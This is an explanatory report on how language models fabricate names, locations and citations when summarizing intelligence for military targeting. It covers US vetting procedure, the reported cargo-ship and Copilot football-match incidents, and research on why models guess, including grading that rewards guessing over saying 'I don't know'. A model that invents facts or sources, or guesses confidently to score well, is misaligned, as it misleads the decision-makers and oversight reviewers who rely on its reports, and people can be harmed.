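# Hallucination and source fabrication when language models summarize intelligence reporting

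## How intelligence reports become a target package, and where model summaries enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, which it learns to do from an enormous body of writing. Intelligence analysts and military targeting staff now use these models to summarize reports, and the summaries sometimes present as fact claims that no source supports. Researchers use "hallucination" and "fabrication" interchangeably for such claims. A fabrication is more dangerous in targeting than in most office work, where it wastes time, because an invented name or a wrong street can end up in the file a commander reads before deciding whether to attack. The risk is already real for intelligence work in general. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted US intelligence report contained false statements about the cargo of a Chinese vessel.

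How far a fabrication gets depends on who checks what at each step from intelligence report to target package. This section describes the American process because the United States has published more of its procedure than most countries.

### From raw report to finished intelligence

Intelligence starts as raw reports. Each is a single item as collected, such as the transcript of an intercepted call, a human source's account, a satellite image or a database entry. A raw report may accurately record something untrue, since a speaker on an intercepted call may be lying or mistaken. An analyst reads many raw reports, weighs them against each other and writes an assessment, known as finished intelligence.

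Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, govern that writing. One, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and clearly distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. They must also express probability in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's public website.

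Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, an analyst adds a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The note gives the originator, the date and an identifier precise enough for a reader to find the document. It should point to the most original usable source, not to a later report that repeats it. A source descriptor covers matters such as the source's access, motives and possible bias, and whether the information is still current. With these details, a reader can open the cited report and compare it with the text, which is the simplest defence against a fabricated citation, provided somebody does it.

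But the rules leave gaps. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it with citations up to 30 days later, possibly long after a strike. The directive also covers only designated products that an agency has reviewed and sent to outside readers, so it doesn't cover a summary that an analyst generates and works from privately. *Sourcing for OSINT*, from Pangea Research, points out that neither directive specifies how analysts should document their use of an AI tool. A separate standard, ICS 206-01, does, but only for open-source work, meaning analysis of public and commercially available information.

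### From finished intelligence to a target

Military staff take over from there, often working with intelligence analysts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US targeting doctrine, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders are considering for possible action. Once staff identify a candidate, they open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, operational, planning and legal material on it. Such a file is commonly called a target package, and it covers the target's identity, location and function, the sources, the expected civilian harm and the legal review. The folder grows in three stages, from basic identification to the detail a strike needs, including exact aimpoints.

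A companion instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), describes the checks in more detail. When the folder reaches the middle stage, the command runs an independent quality review of whether the entry meets the documentation standards. The candidate then becomes eligible for vetting.

In vetting, intelligence agencies check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The command usually sends the target to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Their experts examine nine elements, including the target's identification, location, function and sourcing. Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur, or abstain. The timeline is 10 working days for a routine request and 48 hours for an expedited one. A session should hold about 20 targets because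 the agencies have limited capacity.

Each agency votes on the target by checking it against the intelligence that the agency itself produces, and abstains if it has nothing to check against. A vote can therefore end with three abstentions and one concurrence. If an invented detail lies outside the concurring agency's own reporting, the voting agencies might all be unable to contradict it. The sourcing element offers a second chance to catch the fabrication, if a reviewer follows the citation and finds no source behind it.

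The next step, validation, determines whether the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated officer decides. Roughly, the adviser judges whether the target is lawful given the facts in the folder. Checking those facts is mainly part of vetting. Validated targets go on a target list, and staff later rank them for attack. For targets that planners select well in advance, human reviewers check the list again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

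Press accounts in 2026 described vetting as optional. One of them, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, also relays a former senior intelligence official's remark to the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping the step would be unthinkable. In the 2018 doctrine publication, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do call vetting "an optional process" that the commander initiates, meant for targets at high risk of mischaracterization or with a possible civilian use. Their reason is that vetting every target would take experts away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' answers don't bind the commander, who may strike even after a nonconcur.

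In the 2016 instruction, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", and that forgoing it is permissible but "not recommended" and may significantly raise the commander's operational risk. The official was therefore right about professional custom, and the journalists were right about the rule. Newer editions have replaced both documents, so the exact wording may have changed. Vetting is still taught, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers nomination, vetting, validation and prioritization in one one-hour lesson of a course of about 64 hours.

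### Where a model's summary enters

A language model can enter this chain wherever someone has more to read than they have time for. An analyst might ask it to summarize everything the agency holds on a man. A targeting officer might ask for a first draft of the target description. A vetting expert with 48 hours to review 20 folders might well ask for a summary too, which is a concern because the check could then repeat the error it is meant to catch.

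A model's output draws on trained knowledge, which it absorbed months or years earlier, and on the prompt, which is the text that the user or the surrounding software supplies with the question. A model with no access to an agency's reports can answer only from trained knowledge. Retrieval grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to make the model rely more on the prompt. Software searches a document collection, puts what it finds into the prompt and instructs the model to answer from that.

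In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing call a language model's ability to summarize everything known on a topic too powerful to ignore. They also note that the same input can produce different outputs and that sources may be "wholly fabricated". They ask, as an open research question, whether anyone can verify that such summaries meet Directive 203.

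Judging whether a summary is right is difficult partly because it involves three separate questions: whether the summary is faithful, meaning that the reports state or imply everything in it; whether the reports are true; and whether the summary omits anything that matters. Retrieval grounding addresses faithfulness. It can do nothing about a lying source, and it may make omissions worse if the search misses a report.

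### Three reports about Marek Dovan

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an agency holds three reports that mention the name Dovan.

Report 1 is a database entry from June 2021. It lists Marek Dovan as a logistics officer of an armed group called the Northern Brigade and gives his workplace as a warehouse at 14 Quay Street in the port of Tarsk.

Report 2 is a human source's account from 4 March 2026. According to the source, Marek Dovan of the Northern Brigade left the warehouse in autumn 2025 and now works from an office in the village of Lenz. The source does not name the street. A furniture workshop with about a dozen employees has taken over the Quay Street building.

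Report 3 is an intercept from 9 March 2026. A man the caller addresses only as "Dovan" says he will open his pharmacy on Mill Road in Tarsk at eight on Thursday.

An analyst asks a model to summarize what is known about Marek Dovan. The middle column of the table gives examples of sentences the model might return.

| Kind of error | Sentence in the summary | What the reports contain |
|---|---|---|
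| Invented entity | Dovan takes orders from Colonel Ilya Brandt. | No report names a superior, or anyone called Brandt. |
| Merged identity | Dovan, a logistics officer, also runs a pharmacy. | Report 1 concerns an officer and Report 3 a pharmacist. Only the surname connects them. |
| Wrong location | Dovan's new office is on Mill Road in Lenz. | Report 2 gives Lenz without a street. Mill Road is in Tarsk. |
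| Outdated fact | Dovan works at 14 Quay Street. | True in 2021, according to Report 1. Report 2 contradicts it for 2026. |
| False citation | Dovan left the warehouse in autumn 2025 (Report 3). | The statement comes from Report 2. |

The first three are unsupported claims in the strict sense that the documents neither state nor imply them. They would remain unsupported even if Colonel Brandt did exist and command Dovan, because the summary gave the analyst no grounds for believing it. The merged identity is an error of entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same person, place or object. The officer and the pharmacist may be the same man, but the three reports do not settle the matter, and a careful analyst would say so.

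The outdated fact is harder to catch because it appears word for word in Report 1. A reviewer will notice the problem only by checking the date or having also read Report 2. In the false citation, the claim is supported but the reference is wrong, and an attentive reader can discover the error by opening Report 3. A worse variant cites a Report 4 that does not exist.

Omission can do as much harm as any of these. The summary "A 2021 database entry places Marek Dovan, a Northern Brigade logistics officer, at 14 Quay Street" is faithful and gives the date, but it leaves out the dozen furniture workers, the detail a planner estimating civilian harm most needs. If the source behind Report 2 made up the move to Lenz, even a complete and faithful summary will repeat the lie.

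These errors can be counted per claim or per summary. A claim is the smallest factual statement in a summary that a reader can check on its own. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of ten claims each, and five of the summaries contain one unsupported claim each. The claim-level error rate is 5 percent, but the answer-level rate, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, is 50 percent. Quoting an error rate without its unit can therefore make a system look ten times better or worse.

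### Use and pace in 2026

The Pentagon has language models in at least two very different settings. One is GenAI.mil, a general portal that the department announced in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini, and officials added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). These models are cleared for data only up to the sensitive unclassified level, which rules out classified intercepts and source reports. The Pentagon describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

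The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir, is much closer to the target package. US Central Command ran Anthropic's Claude model through it in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary by two policy analysts (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), reports that the command used the two together to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It puts the whole campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. US officials have confirmed the general use in less detail, saying that AI helped to process intelligence and identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*.

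Claude's position since then is uncertain. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted no such limits. Vincent reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of all national security systems. A federal judge ruled those actions illegal in late August. The Pentagon has other vendors in any case. According to Kane and Chaudhry, in May it raised the number of companies authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

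At the recommended 20 targets a session, vetting 1,000 targets would take 50 sessions, each with a routine allowance of two working weeks. Much of that checking may have happened years earlier, because "generate and prioritize" covers both finding new targets and ranking old ones, and Central Command maintains a list that goes back decades. But old checks may be out of date. US investigators reportedly traced the strike on a school in Minab to outdated data. For targets that were new that day, even expedited vetting allows 48 hours, twice the 24-hour period in which they appeared.

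There is little public evidence on accuracy. The latest test results that Kane and Chaudhry could cite are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Because the test measured object recognition rather than text summarization, it doesn't show how often summaries contain fabrications like Colonel Brandt.

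## Two intelligence reports that carried invented facts

Fabrications in intelligence work rarely become public, because the reports are secret and agencies have little reason to disclose their mistakes. Two cases are known in some detail, one from the US military and one from a British police force. Both can be traced from the chatbot query to the decision that drew on the answer.

### The cargo-ship report

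CNN disclosed the American case on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved commented, so there is no official account to compare it with.

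The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, who had intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. According to a CNN story quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. The chatbot wrongly concluded from this mixture that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

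The analyst missed the error, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source told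 CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

News outlets that retold the story disagree about who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. That looks like a misreading, because in the CNN paragraphs reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into a report that the analyst had put together. The difference matters when designing a review process, because the person closest to the evidence let the claim through, and people further along caught it while a boarding party was getting ready.

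They also disagree about who made the error. CNN attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, but the summary at the top of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both descriptions are defensible, since the chatbot produced the claim and the analyst turned it into a report that others would act on.

No account explains why the officials looked again. They may have caught the error, very late, through a routine check of the sources behind every planned boarding, or mostly by luck, because one person happened to be suspicious. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. The sources did not say how many errors there had been, and an error that nobody catches may never be recognized as an AI error.

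### What remains unknown about the ship

Several facts that would help to explain the failure are missing from the public accounts:

- **The tool.** No account names the chatbot. Since it handled secret intercepts, it presumably ran on a classified network. That would rule out GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal, unless the analyst broke the rules.
- **The prompt.** "What is on this manifest?" and "Could this cargo be part of a nuclear weapons program?" invite very different answers, and a leading question may have supplied the conclusion.
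- **The real cargo.** CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Mistaking industrial pumps for weapons components would be a much smaller error than mistaking furniture for them.
- **The sourcing.** It isn't clear whether the report had the usual endnotes, or whether they pointed to real documents.

The largest gap is what kind of error the chatbot made. It might have misread a real entry on the manifest, for example by treating an ordinary valve as a specialized one. It might have matched this ship's manifest to an intercept about a different ship, merging two identities as happened with the two Dovans. Or it might have invented the nuclear connection, with nothing in the documents to suggest it. A cargo specialist could catch the misread valve, and a reviewer who compared ship names and dates could catch the mistaken match. An invention should be the easiest to expose, because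 a reviewer who asks for the supporting document will find that there isn't one.

Alternatively, the chatbot may have accurately repeated an intercept in which someone was wrong or lying. This fits CNN's account less well, since its sources blame the chatbot for the identification, but an outsider can't rule it out.

Either the analyst pasted real intelligence into the prompt or software retrieved it, so the chatbot was not relying on its training alone. The case is a reason not to assume that access to an agency's own holdings makes a model's conclusions safe.

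### The senators' letter and what followed

Three senior Democratic senators responded with a letter within days. Mark Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Jack Reed is the ranking member of the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons leads the Democrats on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. Reed's office announced the letter on 21 September in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

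IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) gives the fullest account of the senators' letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The senators asked both to give inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, unrestricted access to investigate the ship report and the strike on the school in Minab. They also wanted the inspectors to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, and to make more of their findings public.

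In their letter, the senators cite "a public report" and write of "potential AI-hallucination". They released no new evidence about either incident, so the letter does not independently confirm CNN's story. Members of the intelligence and armed services committees may well know more than they can publish, but nothing in the quoted text shows that they do.

The senators wrote that strong tradecraft should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", particularly when the product could prompt military action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No review process can guarantee that, and human analysts have never met such a standard for their own errors. A more practical reading is that someone should trace each claim to its source before anyone launches an operation based on the report.

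They complained more broadly that the administration had put speed ahead of governance, and criticized it for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on the use of AI in national security. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 does push for speed. The memo announcing it promised leading models to civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", according to the Jerusalem Post. Schuler notes that the Pentagon also has principles requiring its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN found that different organizations within the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures.

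The office meant to turn those principles into practice was understaffed. The Pentagon put it in charge of responsible AI use in 2022. By February 2026, shortly before the false report circulated, it had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to a Government Accountability Office audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Nothing public suggests that a full staff would have stopped the analyst from trusting the model's answer, though it might have produced a common rule for checking such answers.

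Congress continued to ask questions in October. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations. Their topics included vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and document retention. Retention matters because an investigator can reconstruct a case like this one only if somebody kept the prompt, the documents the model received and its answer. No inspector general appears to have published findings on the ship report.

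### The football match that never took place

The British case is less dramatic, but the false claim is much easier to identify. On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the council, the police and other services, had barred Maccabi's supporters from the match in October. West Midlands Police had rated the match as high risk and supplied intelligence about the supporters' past behaviour.

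That intelligence referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham United. There had been no such match.

The force gave Parliament three explanations. In December 2025, senior officers told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the mistake came from scraping social media. On 6 January 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that an officer had searched a system that football police use for reports on previous games, found nothing relevant, and then googled the question. He also said the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to the committee to correct this and apologize. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and he had learned of it only the previous Friday.

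Guildford's January evidence, once corrected, gives a plausible sequence of events. An officer wanted to know about Maccabi's last visit to Britain. The police system held nothing relevant, a possible sign that the match the officer later wrote about did not exist. Copilot supplied the match, and the officer put it in a report that went to people deciding whether supporters could travel.

The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, reviewed the force's work, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, presented his findings to the Commons on 14 January. Cooke found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence that supported a ban and giving too little weight to evidence against one. It had also exaggerated the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 and the number of Dutch police officers deployed. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism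 had influenced the decision. Mahmood told MPs that she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired two days later.

These findings make it hard to blame Copilot for the ban. The match it invented was one of several errors in the intelligence, and the exaggerations about Amsterdam would have remained without the chatbot. The inspectorate mainly criticised human judgment. The force was already inclined towards a ban, so it had little reason to question a detail that seemed to fit.

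### How an official format hid the chatbot

Anyone with a list of West Ham's past fixtures could have found in a few minutes that the match never took place, and the police had days or weeks to do so. The cargo claim was far harder to check because it rested on secret material and a ship at sea. Yet the false match reached the decision-makers and stayed in the record until after the game, while the false cargo claim was caught before anyone boarded the ship. Whether somebody checks a claim evidently depends little on how easy it is to check. People may have been more careful with a claim that could lead to boarding a Chinese ship than with a line about an old football match.

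The main similarity between the two cases is that a chatbot's answer ended up in an intelligence report, where it looked like the work of an analyst who had read the sources. In a chat window, users can see that an answer came from a chatbot, and most know by now that such answers can be wrong. A reader of the report has no visible reason to treat the chatbot's sentences differently from the rest. In the American case, AI also did the formatting, so the analyst did not have to write up the finding, a step that sometimes makes a person notice that the evidence is thin.

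The loss of that warning affected the institutions as well as the readers. Guildford, who ran the force, had prepared to answer questions about this error but still gave MPs the wrong origin for it. US officials learned that AI had been involved only when they went back to the report while an operation was under way.

A label would help with this. The existing American rule on documenting AI use covers only open-source work. But a general notice that a report was "prepared with AI assistance" would soon appear on nearly everything, and readers would stop noticing it. It would have helped little in Birmingham, where the known fabrication was one item among claims that people had gathered and, in some cases, exaggerated. A reviewer needs to know which claims came from a model and which document supports each one, and there was no such document for the West Ham match.

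## Why models invent names, events and sources

When West Midlands Police used Copilot, its output included a football match that never took place. This can happen because a language model can write about an event without any record of it, as long as it has learned how such events are usually described.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. No step in this loop looks up facts. Retrieval grounding happens outside the loop and only adds to the text that the model continues.

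In the Dovan example, a model could invent Colonel Ilya Brandt, a superior no report mentions, in this way. Once it has written "Dovan takes orders from Colonel", the next token will almost certainly begin a name, because a name nearly always follows a rank. If a report in the prompt names Dovan's superior, the model should give that name most of the probability. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over many surnames that suit the region, and the software still picks one. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases. The same applies to brigade numbers and street names.

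In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's small Claude 3.5 Haiku model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat formatting. The model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but a sentence that starts like this normally ends with a sport, so some sport was the best available prediction.

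Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because they are fitted to the patterns of a large body of text, and that any model fitted this way would do so, whatever its design. They do not blame generating text word by word, since people also produce one word at a time.

### What the statistics predict

The test questions were about the lead author, Adam Kalai. When asked for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. When asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different plausible title and a wrong year, and only ChatGPT named the right university.

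Kalai and his co-authors explain such errors by connecting writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random, plausible falsehoods. A language model can act as the judge. It passes a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, namely 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The authors prove that a model that judges badly must also write badly:

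error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold make up the same share of its output as of the training text. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because if the shares differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

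The factor of two comes from adding two kinds of misjudgment. Suppose the judge passes 10 percent of the falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up at least 10 percent of what the model writes. Suppose the judge also rejects 10 percent of the true statements. About 10 percent of a calibrated model's output then also falls below the threshold. There are too few true statements to account for that much output at such low probabilities, so most of it is false. The model therefore misjudges 10 percent of the test set but writes falsehoods about 20 percent of the time.

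Some falsehoods, such as misspellings, are easy to recognize because the truth follows a pattern, but birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts like these, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rule of thumb that a model's error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

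According to an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen once in a sample indicates how often the next item will be one that never appeared. Many birthdays seen once are therefore a sign that many others were never seen. The model's errors come from those unseen birthdays, not from forgetting the ones it saw once, all of which it may have memorized.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the starting figure. Suppose a model learns from 10 million statements of birthdays, of which 2 million concern a person who appears only once. The starting figure is again 20 percent. The first correction is 2 divided by the 364 wrong dates, or about 0.5 percentage points. The second allows for chance in the sample. It is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements, and comes to about 4.2 points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore err at least 15 percent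 of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the second correction alone would be about 90 points, so the theorem would not guarantee any errors.

Questions in intelligence work tend to concern facts that rarely appear in a model's training data, where mistakes are more likely. Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, because it appears in so many documents. The name of a logistics officer's superior may appear in one public document or in none, and a commercial model has presumably never trained on the classified reports that contain it. A model's good answers about the leader of an armed group are therefore weak evidence that it will be right about the leader's driver.

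### How far the bound reaches

The theorem applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on raw text. The chatbots people use have had further training. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that every system must hallucinate. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never fabricate anything, though it would be very bad at predicting text.

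The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. It treats each correct answer as random and unrelated to the others, whereas many real facts are partly predictable. An earlier version of the argument, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), has a similar weakness. That paper began from chatbots' references to articles that did not exist. According to *Innovation* (2026), its original bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities involved. *Innovation* also distinguishes whether a calibrated model must sometimes fabricate from how often it does so. Targeting staff need to know how often, and the 20 percent in the birthday example is only an illustration that does not predict the rate in their reports.

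Other researchers claim that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out their proof, which constructs, for any given model, a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output somewhere. This result is much less useful because the answers are chosen only to make the model wrong, so it can't be used to estimate error rates on ordinary questions. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a failure, just as it counts an invented name. Cossio sensibly concludes that safety-critical decisions need outside checks and human oversight, but the theorem adds little to the case for them.

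### Why "I don't know" loses marks

The later stage of training, called post-training, could teach a model to decline when it has no answer. Kalai and his co-authors also claim that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On 100 questions where a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing right, it would score about ten points by guessing every time, while producing about 90 falsehoods. It would score zero by always declining, so a developer who wants a high score should prefer a model that guesses.

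*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten well-known benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers, so that guessing improves the expected score only above a stated level of confidence. Vempala (2025) argues the same in a talk of the same title and adds that post-training destroys the calibration that base models have.

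The proof that guessing is the best strategy under such grading is short and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that it explains the behaviour of real chatbots. The argument relies on the proof and the review of benchmarks, not on an experiment comparing the same model trained under two grading schemes. Benchmarks measure models after training, and developers can reward something else during training. Other pressures, such as customers' preference for an answer over a refusal, could also produce confident guessing.

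### Guessing rates in late 2026

Current models differ so much in how often they guess that developers probably have some control over it. The best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test of factual recall, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. A revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy.

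Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It roughly measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent, in the results posted by the start of November in the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. OpenAI's newer models had far higher rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

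These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, meaning correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Combined with its 11 percent rate, that implies about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, with the rest partial or declined. A model with 65 correct answers and a 59 percent rate would give about 21 wrong answers, roughly four times as many as Carbon, despite answering more questions correctly.

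Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reduced the rate on the older question set from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. The questions changed before the November result of 59 percent, so that result doesn't show that the rate had risen again. Artificial Analysis also counts the test as one of nine in its overall ranking of models (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). A prominent leaderboard has therefore adopted part of what Kalai and his co-authors asked for, though only in one of its nine tests.

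AA-Omniscience tests recall without documents rather than summarizing, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of the claims in a summary of intelligence reports would be false. The rate is mainly relevant where the reports don't contain an answer and the model can either admit this or supply one itself.

### The signal for a familiar name

Post-training teaches models to decline some questions. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in the normal chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and answered that it could find no definitive record of him. To trace what happened inside the model, they built a more readable substitute for parts of it, made of 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognizable idea. They followed the connections between features to form a hypothesis about the mechanism, then tested it by turning features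 up or down in the original model.

The researchers found that features that promote declining are active by default whenever a user asks something in the chat format. A second group of features becomes active for people and topics the model has learned about, and it suppresses the first. The name Michael Jordan activates this second group, so the model answers "basketball", but Batkin's name does not, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned those features down for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

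The weakness is that a model can recognize a name but lack the particular fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several familiarity features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

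Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar signal with a different technique. By adjusting the signal, they could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized or invent attributes for people it didn't recognize. They found the signal in a base model, but it also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently adapted an existing mechanism.

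If larger models work the same way, people who are only somewhat well known are a particular risk in intelligence work. A model with no documents might decline to answer questions about an obscure man like Dovan. But if it is asked who now commands the bodyguards of a militant leader who is often in the news, it might recognize the leader and supply a name even if it doesn't know the answer.

The evidence for this mechanism is still partial. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features by large amounts to see interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also used short questions without documents, while the prompt in a summarizing task might mention Dovan's name dozens of times. It is not yet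 known whether that repetition makes the name familiar enough to switch off refusal.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A model may cite a document that does not exist, such as Kalai's imaginary dissertations or the fictitious cases that lawyers have cited in court. In an intelligence summary, it could invent a report number. Suppose an agency labels its human-source reports with a prefix, the year and month, and a four-digit serial number, as in HS-2603-0417. A model that has seen a few such labels can reproduce the format. If the claim supposedly comes from a human source in March 2026, the model can infer the prefix and date from the context. Only the last four digits are arbitrary, like a birthday, and readers can't tell by looking whether they are right.

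A reviewer can sometimes expose an invented serial number by looking it up. But if the agency issued 6,000 human-source reports that month, a random serial number has about a 60 percent chance of belonging to a real report on some other subject. Software that checks only whether the number exists would then accept the citation.

In other cases the document is real but does not contain the claim. Claude attributed the paper to Karpathy because the title fitted his field and the model had no better candidate, and a summary can go wrong in the same way. It might cite a real report on the Northern Brigade for the claim that Dovan answers to Colonel Brandt. The citation looks reasonable because the subject fits, and a reader would have to search the report for Brandt to find the error.

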